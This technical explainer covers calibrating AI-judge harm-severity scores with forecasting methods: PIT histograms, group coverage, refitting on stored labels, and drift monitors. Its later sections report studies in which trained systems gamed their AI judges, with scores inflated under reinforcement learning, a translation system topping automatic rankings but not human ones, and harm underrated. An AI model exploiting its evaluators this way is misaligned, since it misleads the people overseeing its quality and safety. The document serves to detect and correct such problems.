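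If the predictive distributions are right, 10% of labels fall below their 10% quantile, half fall below their median, and so on. The probability integral transform (PIT) of a label y is F(y), the predicted probability of a severity no higher than y. If the outcome is continuous and the predictions are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A rank histogram uses the label's rank among the raw scores instead of its position in the finished distribution.

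Whole-number labels need a different version of the PIT. If a model correctly gives harmless answers a 40% chance of a 0, none of those answers can have a PIT value below 0.4, so a histogram would falsely indicate bias. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a randomised PIT, which amounts to picking a random point between F(y − 1) and F(y). Another option is to spread each item evenly over that range. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that this gives the same result as averaging over infinitely many random draws, so it removes the noise that random draws add.

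Suppose an item has a label of 4, and the model gave a 30% probability to 3 or less and 55% to 4 or less. The item's single count then covers the range from 0.30 to 0.55. In a histogram with ten bars, 40% of the count goes to the bar from 0.3 to 0.4, 40% to the next, and 20% to the bar from 0.5 to 0.6. For n items, the formula is

$$\bar F(u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left\{1,\;\max\left\{0,\;\frac{u-F_i(y_i-1)}{F_i(y_i)-F_i(y_i-1)}\right\}\right\}$$

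and the bar from 0.3 to 0.4 has a height of F̄(0.4) − F̄(0.3). *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) uses this histogram, which Czado and colleagues proposed in 2009, and reads its shapes in the usual way:

| Shape | Meaning for severity | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| U | Distributions too narrow | The variance coefficients, or a distribution with longer tails |
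| Hump in the middle | Distributions too wide | The variance, or a fit to single ratings checked against pool means |
| Rising to the right | Labels higher than predicted, so the model understates harm | The intercept and slope |
| Falling to the right | Labels lower than predicted | The intercept and slope |

With 300 labels, each of ten bars should hold about 30 items, and bars between 20 and 40 are no cause for alarm.

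The variance of the PIT values can replace the plot, but not very well. Calibrated distributions give a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, and a larger variance suggests that the distributions are too narrow. Jobst, Möller and Groß (2024), in *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing*, found variances close to 0.083 for all six methods they tested. Yet intervals meant to contain 96.1% of temperatures contained only 90.1% with one method and 95.3% with another.

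A flat histogram doesn't show that the predictions are useful, since predicting the overall label distribution for every item also produces one. The histogram can also be flat because opposite errors in two groups cancel out, such as when the model predicts too much severity for violence and too little for medical advice.

### Coverage in each group

Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the labels of 900 out of 1,000 held-out items. The overall coverage is exactly right, but a breakdown by category might look like this:

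| Items | Number | Inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Everything else | 900 | 830 | 92.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The shortfall is easy to miss, because the other categories are only 2.2 points above the target.

Two different faults could produce the 70%. If the errors are normally distributed, those on medical advice could be 59% larger than predicted, or the predictions could be off by 1.1 standard deviations in one direction, with the spread of the errors as predicted. A PIT histogram for that category alone would be U-shaped in the first case and sloped in the second. Adding variance for medical advice would fix the larger errors, and a separate intercept would fix the bias. Widening every interval would make the other categories worse.

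The number of labels limits how finely the developer can divide the items. If the true coverage is 90%, a category with 30 labels has 21 or fewer (70%) inside their intervals only 0.2% of the time. With ten labels, seven or fewer fall inside 7% of the time, so 70% is weak evidence that coverage is too low. A developer who checks 20 groups should also expect one to fail a 5% test by chance, so it is better to list the groups before looking at the results and to confirm a surprising failure with new labels.

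On a whole-number scale, an interval rarely has a predicted probability of exactly 90%. If the interval from 2 to 7 has a predicted probability of 94%, its target coverage is 94%. The developer should therefore compare the coverage with the intervals' average predicted probability.

Threshold probabilities need the same comparison. If 40 items each have a predicted chance of severe harm above 10%, and those predictions average 18%, about 7 items should be severe, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If 12 are severe, the model probably understates the risk. If there are too few severe labels for this comparison, the oversampling described for the upper tail can supply more.

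### Refitting in weather services and with judges

Forecast errors change with the seasons and with every upgrade of the weather model. A common solution is to refit EMOS each day on a rolling window of about the last 30 days. This adapts quickly but uses little data. In Jobst and colleagues' test at 283 German stations, EMOS with a 30-day window had a CRPS of 1.007, compared with 1.165 for the raw ensemble. A version fitted once to five years of data, with coefficients that vary over the year, reached 0.908. The version with the longer record did better, but its seasonal coefficients may account for some of the difference.

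Weather centres also produce reforecasts by running a new model on past dates whose weather is already on record. This gives the statistical correction years of matching data as soon as the new model goes into use.

A rolling window suits judges poorly. A judge changes all at once when its developer replaces it, so the window would then mix scores from two versions. At ten new labels a week, the old version's scores would take 30 weeks to leave a window of 300 labels. Reforecasting, which runs the new version on past cases, suits judges much better. The developer can keep the labelled items and have the new judge score all of them in an afternoon, whereas a weather centre needs a great deal of computing for the same step. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, puts the cost of a call to a strong judge at $0.00156. At that price, three judges scoring 300 stored items three times each would cost about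 $4, though long conversations would cost more.

The store must contain the exact text the judges saw, every individual human rating, the sampling weight and the rubric. When a new version arrives, the developer runs both it and the old one on the stored items, refits the model, and repeats the five checks before switching.

### What changes between two versions of a judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of such a replacement by having old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column shows how much more of the top-scoring 30% changed between versions than between two runs of the same version.

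| Replacement | Average shift (standard deviations) | Extra change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 12 percentage points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 35 percentage points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 14 percentage points |

The average shift in scores is a poor guide to how a judge has changed. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, and these shifts nearly cancelled out in the average. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific criticisms of each.

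Zhang and Yang recommend making an adjustment if all scores moved together, rescoring everything if the order changed, and keeping the new judge out of use if its scores bunched together. For Qwen, an ordered model fitted on 40 items to map scores between the versions lowered the CRPS from 0.65 to 0.57. For Gemma, every such mapping did worse than no mapping.

A developer with stored labels has an easier task, because EMOS relates the new scores directly to human ratings, without the old scores. A change in the order of the scores may even be an improvement. But if the scores bunch together, no regression can recover the distinctions that the judge no longer makes. The comparison with the overall label distribution would reveal this problem.

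The stored items have to resemble those in use, because the measured shift depends on which items are scored. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on 48 specially chosen proposals, compared with 0.11 on the larger set. The shift between GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the same 48 proposals and 0.73 on the larger set. The type of item also matters. Mistral's new version did poorly on proposals but still separated good from bad when it judged code reviews.

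### A fixed set of 32 conversations

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stored set of only 32 conversations for judges that score how well a conversation went. The human scores come from surveys of the people who took part. A new judge scores the same 32 conversations, and the method then shifts and rescales its scores so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the human scores.

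On other conversations from the same collection, the adjustment reduced the average distance between the judges' overall distributions and the human one from 0.69 to 0.48. It also brought the judges closer together on 200 calls about flight bookings, most of them with AI agents. Their distributions were 1.44 apart on average before the adjustment and within 0.29 of one another after it.

Like quantile matching, this kind of score adjustment can put judges on a common scale even when they have little skill. The judges of the booking calls shared a scale, but most were no better at picking the more successful of two calls than a rule that always picks the shorter one. That rule was right 65% of the time, while people agreed with each other 84% of the time.

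A predictive distribution needs a larger set of human-rated items. Mukherjee and colleagues found that even a linear rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40. With 32, the estimated width of the distribution would have a standard error of about 13% under ideal conditions, and no category would have enough items to check.

### Detecting a silent change

A provider can also change a model without telling its users. Li proposes mixing stored items with human labels into the judge's normal work and tracking the gap between its scores and those labels. The items and labels never change, so the gap can change only if the judge does.

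The difficulty is that people look at such monitors all the time. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of Li's streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead keeps a running total that behaves like a gambler's winnings. On a 0 to 10 scale, for a judge that was right on average at the start, a simple version works like this:

1. Start with a total of 1.
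2. After each stored item, multiply the total by 1 + g/10, where g is the judge's score minus the human label.
3. Keep a second total with 1 − g/10, to detect a judge that has become more lenient.
4. Raise an alarm if either total reaches 40.

If nothing has changed, g averages zero and neither total tends to grow. Each total then has at most a 1/40 chance of ever reaching 40, so the chance of a false alarm from either is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. If the judge starts scoring one point higher and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the first total grows by about 9% per item and reaches 40 after about 43 items.

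In Li's experiments, a more elaborate version detected the replacement of one Gemini model by another in all 60 runs. Li also found that a pooled monitor of a system's quality never detected a mild decline in a single topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Harm categories probably need separate monitors for the same reason, although each monitor needs its own supply of items.

### When a judge has seen the stored items

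Stored items lose their value if they enter a judge's training data, which can happen if the developer published them or took them from public websites. A provider may also keep the data its customers send, depending on the contract.

Zhang and Yang tested whether judges could identify the research papers behind the proposals. The newer Qwen model recognised 29% of them and the older one 12%. This suggests that a labelled set can become less secret with each new version of a judge. However, it doesn't prove that the papers were in the training data, and public conference papers are more exposed than a company's private labels.

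A judge that has memorised labels makes smaller errors on stored items than on new ones, so the fitted distribution becomes too narrow. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 29% of stored items whose labels the judge has memorised, and 1.5 on all other items, including new ones. The fitted standard deviation would be 1.29, and the 80% intervals would contain only 73% of new labels. To detect this, the developer can compare the errors on old items with those on items labelled after the judge's release. WMT25, the 2025 edition of a yearly machine translation contest, used recent texts in its test to limit overlap with training data.

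### Systems trained or selected against the judges

An AI system can change in ways that make it look better to the judges, because its developer may use their scores to train it or to choose which answers it gives. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, since storms don't change in response to forecasts. Checking stored items won't detect this problem, because they contain the old system's answers.

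*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same distinction between changing the judge and changing the system. A new judge can score the existing labelled set, so no new labels are needed. The old labels work for a new system only if the judge makes the same errors on its answers as on the old system's. Otherwise, the new system's answers need labels too.

Selecting answers by their panel score can break the calibration even if nothing else changes. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 2.5 over all answers but only 1 among answers to the same prompt, and the panel's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. EMOS would fit a slope of 0.74. Suppose the system then starts writing 16 answers to each prompt and releasing the one with the lowest panel score.

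| Quantity | Average change |
|---|---|
| Panel score | −3.2 |
| Severity that EMOS predicts | −2.3 |
| Actual severity | −1.0 |

The answers are safer, but the predictions are now more than a point too low. Much of the fall in the score comes from picking answers that the panel rates too leniently.

Training a system on a judge's scores can inflate them further, because the system learns what the judge rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini checking its answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger models, which agreed with human graders about as well as graders agree with each other, checked the same answers but were not used in training. The scores GPT-4o mini gave rose sharply, while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Among the medical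 criteria that GPT-4o mini newly counted as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better judge didn't solve everything, because strong judges still preferred the untrained model when they compared whole answers without the list of criteria. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the scores given by small judges used in training kept rising while those given by a stronger judge fell. Judges that reasoned before scoring delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

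These experiments mostly rely on other AI judges to show that the scores had become misleading, but the translation contest also had human raters. Before the human results were in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use automatic scores to choose their translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. In the human ranking for English to Japanese, it shared 8th to 12th place.

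The organisers suggest that its training is the reason, because the training used an AI judge and a trained metric as the reward. The training judge ran on DeepSeek V3, while the judges in the ranking ran on GPT-4.1 and Command A. If the organisers are right, replacing the model behind a judge is not enough protection. That would fit with the finding that judges from different developers share errors.

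The scores did reflect some real quality, though. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best entry in its restricted class for ten language pairs. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four AI judges preferred a trained model to the original in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. The majority of the human annotators preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, so most of the improvement also showed up in human judgments.

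*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared an AI judge with three people on 150 responses from models that the researchers had trained against a judge's scores. The judge ordered the responses about as well as a person did, but in two of the three test environments it rated them as less harmful on average than the people did. Underrating harm this way doesn't change the order of the responses, but it makes the estimated probability of exceeding any severity threshold too low.

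### Signs that call for fresh labels

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a warning sign that requires no human labels. During training, a stronger judge from another model family also scores the answers that the training judge scores. A constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap between their scores, so a growing gap suggests that the system is exploiting the training judge.

But biases often vary. The judge in *FUSE* overrated safe answers much more than unsafe ones, so the gap would grow from 17 to 29 points if the share of safe answers rose from 50% to 90%, even without exploitation. Scores that move in opposite directions are much stronger evidence of exploitation than a widening gap.

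Fresh labels, from a random sample of the current system's outputs, are due when any of these occurs:

- The system has a new model, new tools or new training, especially if AI judges supplied the reward or chose the answers.
- The panel's severity scores fall, but complaints, incidents or the scores of a judge outside the training don't.
- Many new items have panel scores, categories or languages that are rare among the stored ones.
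- A new judge makes smaller errors on stored items than on recent ones.
- The rubric, the raters or their instructions change.
- Coverage falls in a routine sample.

For the last of these, a developer could label 30 random outputs a month. If the 90% intervals are right, 23 or fewer labels will fall inside them in fewer than 3% of months. An alarm set to go off at 23 or fewer would still go off falsely in about one year in four, for the same reason that Li's repeated tests did. Lowering the threshold to 21 would reduce that to about one year in 40, but the alarm would miss smaller declines.

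The first fresh labels should be used to re-estimate the intercept. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, 50 labels estimate the average error on the new system's outputs with a standard error of about 0.2 points. The slope and the width can keep their old values until there are a few hundred fresh labels, unless the PIT histogram of the fresh labels already has a clear U shape.
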